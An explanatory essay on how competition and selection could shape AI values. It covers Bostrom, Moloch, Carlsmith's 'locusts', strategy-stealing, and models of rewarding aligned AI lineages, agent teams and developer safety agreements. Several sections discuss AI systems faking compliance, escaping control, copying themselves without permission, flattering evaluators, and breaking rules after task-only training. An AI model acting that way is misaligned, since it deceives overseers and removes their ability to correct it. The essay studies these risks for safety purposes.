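In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways competition could remove what people value from a technologically advanced future. Both involve minds that run on computers and can copy and edit themselves.

In one scenario, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, much as a firm outsources its accounting. If the programs can do this work without consciousness, consciousness may disappear, leaving an economy that still grows and produces new inventions but has nobody in it who feels anything.

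In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up everything they enjoy. Bostrom suggests that people may have evolved activities such as music, humour and dancing partly to show off their qualities. Minds on computers might have more efficient ways to do this. Art would then use resources without helping them compete, and minds that replaced it with nonstop repetitive work would multiply faster.

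Bostrom presents these as possibilities, not forecasts. Compound growth makes them plausible. Suppose two minds start with equal resources and earn 10% a year on them. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other spends half of them on music. After 100 years, the music lover is about 130 times richer than at the start, but it owns less than 1% of their combined wealth.

### Moloch

In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected examples of a common pattern in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value, and those who refuse fall behind. He named the pattern after Moloch, a demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl".

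One example is a lake with a thousand fish farms that would each earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses only $1, and every other owner has the same incentive.

Alexander names four things that hold such races back: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that competitors are often trying to produce something people want, and coordination. As Mowshowitz explains in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Alexander thinks only coordination could keep working once technology is advanced enough. For example, a factory owner has to let human workers sleep but can run machines all night.

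*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. At the lake, this small amount of goodwill achieves much more if the owners use it to fund enforcement than if it only affects each owner's decision about their own filter. Suppose each owner cares about a neighbour's dollar 5% as much as about their own. Switching off a filter then feels like losing about $51, which is still much less than the $300 it saves. But if each owner gave 5% of a $700 profit to a common fund, they would have $35,000 a month to pay inspectors.

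### Two kinds of defeat

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in July 2025 that Alexander and others had conflated problems that need different solutions. He distinguished labour from the values that direct it and the things those values concern. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith expects machines eventually to do nearly all work better than people, but human values could remain competitive because AI systems could earn and defend resources on people's behalf.

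Carlsmith also divided the alignment tax into two parts. The tax is the competitive disadvantage of making an AI system pursue good values rather than whatever is easiest or most profitable. One part is technical. For instance, clicks are easy to count, so it is easier to train a system to attract readers than to improve their lives. Better research could reduce this part. The other part comes from the values themselves. A company whose AI system refuses to bribe officials will lose some contracts, even if building in the refusal took no extra work. Carlsmith thinks this second part explains why many people find scenarios like gradual disempowerment frightening even when they assume technical alignment works.

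The fish farms are in a negative-sum competition. Every owner would rather have all the farms use filters than have the lake fill with waste, so nobody has a reason to oppose an agreement that binds everyone. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases because better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

Another of Alexander's examples is harder to solve. A few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, rats that spend all their time looking for food raise more young, until there are no artists left. The artists' values made them less competitive, and if the remaining rats care only about food and offspring, they have no reason to agree to bring art back.

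### The strategy-stealing assumption

Good values would not be at a disadvantage if the people who held them could copy whatever their rivals did. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined that AI systems with bad values control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He assumed that for any strategy those systems could use to gain lasting influence, an equally large group of people could use a similar strategy to gain about as much.

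If people start with 99% of the influence and no competitor has an advantage, people should expect to keep that 99%. Christiano credits the argument for this to Jessica Taylor. Suppose people are divided into 99 groups, each as powerful as the AI systems. There are then 100 equally powerful competitors, and by symmetry each can expect an equal share of the influence.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy to win. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

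The symmetry argument requires a fixed total, so that one side can gain only what another loses. It can fail if competitors can destroy things. A system that doesn't care whether a city survives can threaten to destroy it, and the people who live there can't make the same threat without risking what they want to protect.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a different problem in the comments on the post. He argued that people may not understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI system that goes along with its users' mistakes will lose to one that plans far ahead. Christiano replied that he had in mind something like acquiring resources that the user can later put to any purpose, while keeping the user in control, rather than a specific instruction such as starting a car company. An AI system with that task could use everything its rivals know about which resources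 will matter. This is a good answer for people who give their systems that task, but Christiano also worried that many people would hand their resources to a badly aligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

The two also disagreed about how much patience matters. People want things now as well as in the distant future, whereas an AI system might care only about the future. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage for the AI system, since whatever people save can grow just as fast. Wei Dai answered that a one-time advantage could still cost people much of the future. Both can be right, because the size of the advantage depends on how much people save. If people save half of their 99% and the AI systems save all of their 1%, people will own 98% of the savings. If people save only a hundredth, they will own about half.

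### Whether patience protects values

Bostrom's music lover could also reinvest everything for a century, as its rival does, and buy its music afterwards. If all agents were this patient, their values would no longer affect how fast they grew, so the selection term of the Price equation would be zero for those values. A system that wanted happy people would behave just like one that wanted paperclips until the time came to spend.

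A patient agent may never reach a point where it can safely spend its resources on things it values, such as music. If its rivals are still competing after a century, that spending is as dangerous as it was at the start. Patience works best if competition eventually eases, perhaps because everyone's property is secure.

The other difficulty is that the music lover's successors must still love music, and checking this may be expensive. Suppose that two lineages begin at the same size. The careful one checks every new system, which slows its growth by 1% per generation but preserves its founder's values perfectly. The careless one doesn't check, and in each generation 2% of the systems that still hold its founder's values lose them. After 100 generations, the population looks like this:

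| Values held | Share of all systems |
|---|---|
| The careful founder's | 27% |
| The careless founder's | 10% |
| Others that arose in the careless lineage | 63% |

The careful founder benefited from checking, since its values are now more common than its rival's. But the careless lineage makes up nearly three-quarters of the population, and after 500 generations it would make up more than 99%. In this example, selection favours systems that don't care what their successors want, which is as bad for a system devoted to paperclips as for one devoted to people. If checking still takes substantial resources, a future dominated by one fixed and worthless goal is therefore less likely, but so is a future in which AI systems faithfully serve human values forever.

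Nobody knows how much work it would take to check that an AI system's successor keeps its values. An exact copy needs almost no checking, but a lineage that only copies itself will fall behind while rivals are still finding better designs. A deep redesign could be very difficult to check. If technology eventually stopped improving, copying would be enough, and a lineage that checks its successors would no longer be at much of a disadvantage.

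### Paperclips and locusts

A paperclip maximiser is a standard example of a capable AI system with a worthless goal. It can still make a good bargaining partner, because it needs resources to make paperclips and so has reason not to waste them. Carlsmith contrasts it with a "locust", an agent whose only goal is to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. He worries that locusts could gain an advantage by burning resources that any other agent would want to keep. For example, a locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

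In a hypothetical example, two civilisations compete for 100 galaxies. Each can hold back or race, and racing uses up 40% of whatever they reach.

| What they do | Galaxies reached | Galaxies' worth left to use |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one races | 90 for the racer, 10 for the other | 54 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

A paperclip maximiser would have 54 galaxies' worth of material if it alone raced, 50 if both sides held back, and 30 if both raced. It is tempted to race, but it has good reason to accept an enforceable agreement to hold back. A locust would reach 50 galaxies with or without the agreement, and the agreement would stop it from burning anything, so it has no reason to accept.

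Carlsmith concludes that coordination cannot solve the problem of locusts. He may be slightly too pessimistic, since a locust could agree to a border if fighting would slow its growth. But it would use up everything on its own side and then want more, so the border would last only while its neighbour could defend it.

Some people expect defence to be easy in space. Sending an attacking force across interstellar distances is slow and takes a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a galaxy first may be able to hold it with a small part of its resources. But the most efficient structures may be too big to dodge an attack, and it may be physically possible to start a chain reaction that destroys everything in its path. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is this easy at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. The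 80% can only be a guess, since no one has experience of war between stars.

Easy defence also makes arriving first more valuable, which favours locusts because they travel fastest. The size of their advantage depends on how fast everyone else can travel. If ordinary probes moved at 99.9% of the speed of light, a locust could reach a galaxy 100 million light-years away at most about 100,000 years before them. That is a tiny fraction of the journey time, but it could be plenty of time to build defences. Civilisations that delayed their launch to think about what they wanted would also arrive later, and could find defences already built.

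Locusts may also never arise in real competition, since Carlsmith admits that he found them by searching all possible values for the ones hardest to beat. He still sees a pressure toward such values, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may grow faster. This pressure would be weak among patient agents, which already grow as fast as they can to serve later plans. It would be stronger where those plans require restraint, such as leaving a galaxy unburned or checking a successor.

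Locusts might be conscious, so a world of them might not be as empty as Bostrom's first scenario. They would probably have to be very intelligent to build starships and defeat rivals, and Carlsmith thinks it possible that any mind able to understand itself is conscious. That would be little comfort if they were miserable. He thinks trying to prevent such a world is justified because it could plausibly be terrible.

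### Other possible disadvantages

Good values can also rule out useful strategies, such as breaking the law, as Hendrycks's evasive agent does. The most competitive strategy may be one, such as running a tyranny, that good agents couldn't adopt without defeating their own purpose. Liberal democracies have competed well, but only for about a century, and in that time states still needed human workers and soldiers.

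Simple goals have an advantage because they are easier to agree on and to check. Investors can agree to maximise profit and see each year how much their AI system has made. A group that wants its system to help people live well may spend years arguing about what that means. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others, whatever their merits.

People need food, clean air and protection from weapons, so an AI system that cares about them has more to defend than one that cares only about its computers. But an AI system with bad values can have similar burdens. A dictator's AI system has to protect the dictator, and one that collects paperclips has to guard them.

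The size of the disadvantage depends on what good values require. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used all the Sun's energy would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet to people. But ensuring that every worker in that civilisation enjoyed its work could slow growth everywhere, however rich the civilisation became. Leaving Earth to people could also be a large sacrifice while nearly all industry is still there, so the early years may be the most dangerous for people.

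### Whether competition could create good values again

In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued, to the contrary, that fierce competition created human values. Groups whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection makes people help, anger makes them punish cheats, and curiosity makes them explore. Societies later turned such feelings into ideals like justice and duty, which they teach to each generation. Like Heylighen, Millidge thinks language models have already picked up these ideals from human writing.

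Millidge also doubts that competition leaves a single winning type. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete intensely for light and nutrients in water that is much the same everywhere. No organism can be best at everything, because energy used for one ability isn't available for another. Selection also favors organisms that can exploit a species once it becomes common, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Carlsmith makes a related point about power with the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. There may therefore be no single most competitive set of values.

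This is a good argument that competition can preserve variety, but the variety includes parasites and lions that kill cubs. Millidge accepts that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AI systems may not meet them all:

| Condition | Why it helps | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can unite against a bully | One system might become stronger than all the rest together |
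| Gains from working together | Both sides do better by trading than by fighting | Systems with a single goal have less to trade than people, who want many things |
| Ways to deal with cheats | Cheating doesn't pay | They might read each other's internal states, leaving little need for rules against lying |
| Memory and reputation | Today's behaviour affects tomorrow's partners | They could remember every past dealing |
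| Good communication | Allies can make plans | They could share internal states directly instead of talking |
| Limited ability to calculate | It is easier to follow a rule such as "don't steal" | They might work out exactly when stealing pays |

Several of these differences would make AI systems better at cooperating than people are. Millidge suggests that some could merge into larger minds, as single cells once joined to form animals. Enough merging could produce a singleton, though perhaps one whose values were acceptable to the minds that had joined it.

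The last condition shows that a system can cooperate without having good values. A system that calculates when to cheat may behave perfectly for centuries because its calculations always favor waiting. If they came to favor cheating, it would have no loyalty to its partners to hold it back.

### Whether cooperation would include people

The condition most worrying for people is the need for roughly equal power. Powerful AI systems might restrain each other but have no reason to show restraint towards anyone much weaker. Reciprocity gives them a reason only while people have something to offer, and kin selection gives them none.

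Suppose eleven AI systems each hold 9% of the world's power, people hold 1%, and any group with more than half can impose its will. Six AI systems have 54% and can win without people. Five have 45%, and adding people brings them only to 46%. People's support never changes who wins, so nobody needs to offer them anything for it. If there were instead ten AI systems with 9% each and people held the other 10%, people could give a group of five a majority, and AI systems would have a reason to offer them something for their support.

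AI systems might respect people's property even if they didn't need people's support. If the strong seized the wealth of the weak, each AI system would have to fear being next. A similar fear is one reason societies don't confiscate the savings of people over 80, even though many no longer work. The comparison is imperfect because most young people expect to grow old, and no AI system expects to become human. But most AI systems can expect newer ones to overtake them, so they would benefit from a rule that protects the property of anyone who has fallen behind. Such a rule could cover people as well, but AI systems might instead write a narrower one that protects only outdated AI systems.

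Millidge's more promising suggestion is to make as many AI systems as possible care about people from the start. Their values could differ, as long as they overlapped enough. If six of the eleven systems cared about people, they would have enough power to protect them, even if people had little power themselves. But those six would also have to keep up with the other five. Together with people, they would start with 55% of the power, and if protecting people made their side grow 1% more slowly each year than the other side, they would lose their majority in about 20 years.

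## Making it pay for AI systems to benefit people

If protecting people makes some AI systems grow 1% more slowly each year, people can cancel the disadvantage by giving those systems something that adds 1% a year to their growth. Such help acts on selection rather than transmission. Lo and Zhao worked out when it succeeds in their model of human and AI coexistence, and how it can stop working.

In the model, every copy of an AI system uses the same amount of computing power and takes one of two actions in each AI generation. The aligned action provides a service to people, such as public-health work, and uses a fraction $c$ of the resources the copy could have used to replicate. The self-directed action uses all of those resources for replication. "Aligned" is narrower here than in ordinary use, because it covers only help that leaves the helper with fewer resources for replication.

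Most generations are normal, but with probability $p$ a shock hits all the copies in a lineage at once, as a fault in their shared weights might. The lineage can restore some copies by itself, and people restore others. People try to pick out the aligned copies, helping an aligned copy with probability $s$ (their accuracy) and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. They can also reward copies in normal generations, with the same accuracy.

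### Why the help has to be targeted

Suppose that one lineage's public-health work makes people richer, and they spend more on AI, which raises every lineage's growth factor by 10%. The work reduces the helpful lineage's own growth factor by 5%, so its net gain is only 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045), while a rival that did nothing gets the full 10%. Both grow faster than before, but the helpful lineage becomes smaller relative to its rival every generation. AI systems as a whole may depend on human prosperity, while each lineage does best by leaving the work to others. The dependence on people that Butler hoped would make machines kind is therefore not enough by itself.

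Help that goes mainly to aligned copies can change this. Let $B$ be the reward that people give a copy in a normal generation, as a fraction of what the copy normally produces. An aligned copy is more likely to receive it than a self-directed one, by a margin of $2s-1$. Selection favours full alignment if

$$(2s-1)B \ge c$$

This is Hamilton's rule with the accuracy of people's help in place of relatedness. If alignment puts a copy at a 5% disadvantage and people are 90% accurate, a reward of 6.25% is enough to offset it. If people can't tell the two kinds of copy apart ($s = 0.5$), no reward is large enough.

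Paying a 6.25% reward to nine in ten copies would cost people about 5.6% of everything AI systems produce. People could easily afford that while the AI economy is small, but if it grew to ten times their own income, the rewards would take more than half of that income.

### Alignment as insurance

Selection can favour some alignment even if people give no rewards in normal times and only restore copies after shocks. Let $h$ be a lineage's ability to restore its own copies, as a fraction of people's ability to do so. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run then has an aligned share of

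$$f = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)h}{2s-1}$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The ratio $p/c$ is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises if shocks are common and falls if alignment is expensive. The middle term subtracts the protection that self-directed copies get when people restore them by mistake. The last term subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

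With a 2% chance of a shock, a cost of 5%, 90% accuracy and no self-restoration, the best share is 0.4 − 0.1225, or about 28%. To see why a mixture wins, compare three lineages over 50 generations that include one shock. After the shock, people restore 10 of every 100 copies in a wholly self-directed lineage, 32 in the mixed lineage and 90 in a wholly aligned one. The table gives each lineage's size relative to the self-directed one:

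| Aligned share | After 49 normal generations | After the shock as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 28% | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The wholly aligned lineage gives up too much for protection, and the self-directed one has too little protection. No copy has to plan this, because lineages with a better mixture of alignment and self-direction grow faster.

The best share depends heavily on people's accuracy and on self-restoration. These figures keep the same shock probability and cost:

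| People's accuracy | No self-restoration | A tenth of human capacity | A fifth of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

When people judge systems with 90% accuracy, alignment disappears once a lineage's capacity to restore itself exceeds about 23% of people's. Even if a lineage cannot restore itself at all, none of its copies will be aligned unless people's accuracy exceeds about 78%. That accuracy is hard to reach if systems can flatter the people who judge them, as GPT-4o did.

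### How the incentive wears away

AI systems may come to depend less on people for recovery. Lo and Zhao let lineages use resources for their own recovery instead of for helping people. In the example, if each restored copy counts as one unit of recovery, aligned work yields 16 units per unit of resources (0.8 divided by 0.05). If better backup technology lets a lineage get more than 16 units from the same resources, selection favours putting them into self-recovery, and the aligned share drops straight to zero.

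Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's chance of being restored falls as the population grows. If a lineage's own capacity starts at a twentieth of people's, the ratio passes 0.23 once the AI population has grown about four and a half times, and selection no longer favours alignment. This applies to help that people have to ration, such as replacement hardware, but not to software patches, because one patch can repair any number of copies.

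People may also leave the work of judging AI systems to others. Suppose that careful people are 90% accurate and everyone else chooses at random which copies to help. The average accuracy stays above 78% only if at least 69% of people are careful. But checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits of aligned AI equally, careless people benefit just as much without checking. In the model, careful people then disappear. If careful people keep part of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can spread, but only once enough people are already careful.

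In that part of the model, carefulness passes from parent to child, and careful people have fewer descendants. Human reproduction is far too slow for this to be the main danger, but customers can stop reading safety reports within a year for much the same reason. Unlike the people in the model, customers can pay someone else to check. A tax-funded public agency would spread the cost over everyone who benefits, though it would have to stay accurate and independent of the companies it judges.

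Punishing self-directed systems seems a simpler solution, but Lo and Zhao show that it can reward fakes. They consider four types of AI system. One is self-directed, one complies honestly at a cost of 10%, one pays 15% to fake compliance, and one pays 20% to escape control. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and honest systems 10% of the time, and a penalty reduces the number of descendants of any system they judge to be self-directed. The figures are growth factors, where 1 is the growth of a self-directed system without penalties:

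| Penalty | Self-directed | Honest | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Honest systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A heavier penalty hurts the honest systems that evaluators misjudge, while systems that fake compliance always avoid it. If evaluators made mistakes only 5% of the time, the range would widen to any penalty above about 11%, including the maximum. But if faking were less of a burden than honest compliance, no penalty could make honesty the best strategy.

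People may also lose control of AI systems, for example if the systems learn to copy themselves without permission. People can make aligned systems common before that happens, but afterwards the incentives still in place will determine which type spreads. Targeted help is therefore most useful if it starts before people lose control. If it starts later, aligned systems will have to recover from whatever share they have left.

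Reliable AI can weaken people's control. In another version of the model, people can give up 30% of their growth to keep skills that don't depend on AI, and only those who have these skills reproduce when AI fails. Suppose a human generation lasts 50 AI generations. If AI fails in one AI generation in 100, everyone keeps the skills, and people can impose penalties of up to 50%. If it fails in only one in 500, about 32% keep them, and the maximum penalty falls to 16%. This is less than the 20% that AI systems lose by being aligned in the example, so honest compliance no longer benefits them. Real failures would rarely be so deadly, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital that stops training staff to work without its AI systems because the systems hardly ever break down.

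### When some alignment is too little

The share of aligned activity that best helps a lineage grow may be lower than the share people need. Suppose a unit of aligned activity benefits people twice as much as a unit of self-directed activity harms them. AI activity then does more good than harm only if more than a third of it is aligned. The 28% in the worked example would fall short, and the harm would grow as AI systems became more numerous relative to people.

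Human survival depends on whether AI systems need people. If an AI lineage can't restore itself, a shrinking human population restores fewer copies after each shock. AI numbers then fall, the harm eases, and people can recover. If AI systems can outgrow people without human help, nothing stops the human decline. A shrinking population also has less help to offer, so selection favours even less alignment.

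Luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which people's capacity to restore AI systems grew with the human population. Every run began in the same state, with less alignment than people needed in the long run. In 52% of the runs, alignment passed that level within ten human generations. In one of those runs, five shocks in the first human generation kept the number of AI systems down while the human population grew. In a run with only one early shock, the AI population grew too quickly and people declined towards extinction.

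For lineages that couldn't restore themselves, the researchers also tried 400,000 combinations of shock probability, cost, accuracy and required share to see how often alignment would be sufficient. The favoured share was high enough in 2.4% of the combinations. This rose to 36% when people also gave a 20% reward in normal generations. The ranges were illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. Nobody has a record of shocks from which to estimate $p$, for instance. But the comparison suggests that people should not rely on rescue alone.

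Steady rewards are also preferable because insurance requires copies of the same system to behave differently, and copies of one model tend to behave alike. If all the copies in a lineage act alike in each generation, the lineage can no longer hedge, and the best share of aligned copies in the worked example falls from 28% to zero. A reward that offsets the disadvantage of alignment in normal generations works whether or not copies act alike, because aligned copies then do at least as well as self-directed ones, with or without a shock.

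The benefits and harms to people are also assumptions, since the model has no economy to produce them. Its AI systems also don't try to influence the people who judge them, beyond faking and escape. The thresholds are most useful for showing what to monitor, such as how well people can identify helpful systems and how much those systems still need from people.

### Performance against rules

People usually reward AI systems for finishing tasks, and only sometimes for following rules. The two can conflict, as when someone urgently asks an assistant for a confidential document. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, examines how selection shapes whether AI systems finish the task or follow the rule.

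As in Lo and Zhao's comparison of three modes of evolution, only copies that make the rewarded choice have descendants, so a lineage grows fastest if its copies split in proportion to how often each choice is rewarded. In the main example, people reward finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of copies therefore finish the task and 20% follow the rule. The average copy then makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), compared with 80% for a copy that always finishes the task.

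A developer who doesn't know these odds can try to set the choice in several ways. A system that always finishes the task does best in a sandbox (a test environment) where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is finished. Harris's objective criteria could also favor such a system if they left out conduct. That system would fail as soon as people rewarded following a rule.

Giving fixed weights to the task and the rule avoids this, but it lets an important enough task override the rule. If urgency makes the assistant at all more likely to send a document, a sufficiently urgent request will make it almost certain to send even a document that nobody should ever share. If urgency has no effect, the assistant will refuse too many reasonable requests.

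A system can instead learn from experience in each kind of situation. If people rewarded the task $k$ of the $n$ times a situation came up, the system finishes the task with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This probability approaches the true probability of reward as experience accumulates. Brennan and colleagues call the process socialization when people supply the rewards. They simulated 144 kinds of situation, including 60 in which people never rewarded the task. After 20,000 generations, the learning system had lost about a fifteenth as much growth as the best fixed weights.

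A system that learns can also unlearn. Suppose people have always rewarded a particular rule, and a developer then trains the system in a sandbox that rewards only the task:

| Times people rewarded the rule | Sandbox rounds until half the copies break it | Rounds until a violation is more likely than not, checking one copy per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

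With a hundred times as much experience, the system takes a hundred times as long to reverse its habit but only about nine times as long to break the rule for the first time. Large deployments make early violations even more likely. If evaluators checked 100 copies per round instead of one, the 37 rounds in the last row would fall to four.

The protection comes from remembering older results. If a system moves a tenth of the way towards each new result and forgets older ones, seven sandbox rounds are enough to reverse any amount of earlier training. Small neural networks behaved similarly. One network learned to predict which choice people would reward and kept practising on its whole history. After 21 sandbox rounds per situation, 12% of its choices broke rules that people had always rewarded it for following. For similar networks that practised only on their newest experience, the figure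 was more than 97% after 3.5 rounds. It is unclear whether large language models would do the same, and Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to find out.

For a rule that people never want broken, a developer can build in a ban that no later training changes. If the developer is wrong and people want an exception 5% of the time, the lineage in the model will last an average of 20 situations where the rule applies. That result depends on the harsh assumption that a copy leaves no descendants if it makes the wrong choice. A mistaken ban is less dangerous in practice, because a real assistant that was too strict would more likely lose only some customers, and it could ask for permission, which the model doesn't allow.

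A bigger problem is that the system learns whatever people reward. If users prefer flattery to candour in 80% of conversations, it will learn to flatter them in 80%. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the people giving rewards may not represent everyone, and that what they reward can differ from what they ought to value.

### One hen or the whole cage

A breeder who measures the right trait can still get bad results by rewarding the wrong unit. Egg producers used to choose hens by how many eggs each laid, but a hen in a group can also affect how many her neighbours lay. If she pecks them, they may lay fewer or die, and her own record won't show it.

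*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that selected whole cages instead. Each cage held hens with the same father, and the breeder kept or rejected the family based on how the group did. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. The number of eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237, mainly because far more hens survived. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

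The experiment compared these birds with an unselected line that lived in single cages, where 9.1% died. Group selection had thus made a crowded cage about as safe as living alone. This comparison couldn't show what individual selection would have done, but a later one came closer. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a commercial line that breeders had selected for about 20 years by performance in single cages. In cages of 12, without the usual trimming of beaks, the lines had very different death rates by 58 weeks of age:

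| Line | How breeders selected it | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Individually, in single cages | 89% |
| Unselected | Not at all | 54% |
| Group-selected | By cage | 20% |

The commercial hens laid the most eggs when they lived alone, but the group-selected hens did best in groups. Individual selection had improved the trait that breeders measured while making the birds worse for the hens living with them.

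Selection among groups is usually weak in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that it works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange members, and when no member of a failed group breeds again. A breeder can arrange all these conditions. The groups don't always have to consist of close relatives. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes flour beetles that responded to selection among randomly formed groups but not to selection among individuals.

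Breeders can also reward individual performance if they choose each animal's neighbours carefully. Muir and colleagues describe an experiment that selected individual quail for weight. When birds lived with relatives, the response to selection was at least ten times as strong as in random groups, and fewer birds died. In a family cage, genes that lead a bird to harm its neighbours also hold that bird back, because its relatives tend to share those genes.

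### Scoring AI agents by team

Developers face the same choice when several AI agents work together. Suppose a company scores each of its coding agents by the number of tasks it completes. An agent can raise its score by leaving untidy code for others to fix, just as an aggressive hen can raise her output at her neighbours' expense. If the company instead scores the whole team on how well the finished software works, the untidy code counts against every agent.

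A simulated selection process with current language models went wrong in much the same way. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players contribute to a shared target and risk losing what they kept if the group misses it. Selecting models by their individual payoffs within one group favoured the model that contributed least. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games after this selection, compared with 76% when the researchers chose models at random. Selection favoured a different model once the population reached seven or eight agents.

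Small groups can give cooperative agents an advantage without central scoring. In two of Willis and Leibo's games, cooperative instructions remained common when groups had only four members. Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and those groups can earn enough for others to copy them.

Team scores have drawbacks too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes the persistent problem of "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the rest of the team. A single score at the end also gives each agent little information about what it did well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that such a score gives routine chatter as much credit as a message that solved the problem.

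One solution is to keep the team's result as the goal but estimate how much each agent contributed to it. *COSAC* (2026) tested this with four small language models that answered science questions in turn. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the right answer, the final score was 0.910 with individual estimates and 0.838 with a standard method. When each agent was rewarded for its own correct answers, the standard method scored slightly higher. Both differences were small relative to the uncertainty, and the experiment used only ten questions, so it is weak evidence that estimating each agent's contribution helps.

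Another solution, suggested by the quail, is to test each agent in a team of its own copies. An agent that leaves work for others would then do badly, because its copies would do the same. But the test wouldn't show how the agent treats other systems, which it may exploit even if it cooperates with its copies.

Selecting hens by cage made them safer because the birds that were pecked lived in the cage, so their deaths lowered its score. The people AI agents affect, however, are often outside the team. A sales team of perfectly cooperative agents could deceive customers more effectively than a team of quarrelling ones, and if it were scored on sales, it would be rewarded for doing so. For cooperation to serve customers, the company would have to include what happens to them in the team's score, for example by deducting refunds and losses that customers discover a year later.

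## Limiting the competition: agreements, rules and central control

A company that judges its AI agents partly on customers' losses may lose business to one that judges them only on sales. People can reduce the pressure to ignore those losses by limiting competition. Developers can agree to hold back, governments can penalise those that take risks, and a central authority can decide which AI systems anyone may copy.

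### When agreements enforce themselves

Suppose two developers each choose between full precautions and a risky shortcut:

| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival is safe | Its payoff if the rival takes risks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 0 |
| Risky | 5 | 1 |

Both players would rather be safe together (3 each) than take risks together (1 each). But each gets more by taking risks, whatever the other does, so if they play only once, neither has an incentive to keep a promise to be safe.

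Repetition can make the promise hold. Suppose each developer stays safe until it sees the other cheat, and takes risks from then on. Cheating earns 5 instead of 3 until the other notices, and 1 instead of 3 in every round after that. If each round has a probability $\delta$ of leading to another, and cheating comes to light after $k$ rounds, it pays to keep the agreement if

$$\delta^k \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

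If the other developer notices cheating after one round, a 50% chance of another round is enough to deter it. If cheating stays hidden for four rounds, the chance has to be at least 84%. Inspections help because they reveal cheating sooner.

Two developers could keep a safety agreement without inspections if the shortcut were so dangerous that a lone risk-taker could expect a payoff of only 2. Neither would then gain by breaking away from mutual safety, and each would only have to trust the other to understand this. At the other extreme, a developer might win the race for good by cheating once. Inspectors would then have to catch the cheating before it succeeded, because there would be no later round in which to punish it.

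AI developers can hide a lot because most of their research happens inside their own data centres. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose what they use their computing power for and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then shift computing away from making models more capable. In one illustration, the share used for that purpose falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. This makes the agreement easier to accept, since companies can still earn money from the computing they divert.

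Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that this would help but that developers could game it. They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit.

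They still think perplexity is harder to game than a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). OpenAI itself treats safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### The pauses of 2026

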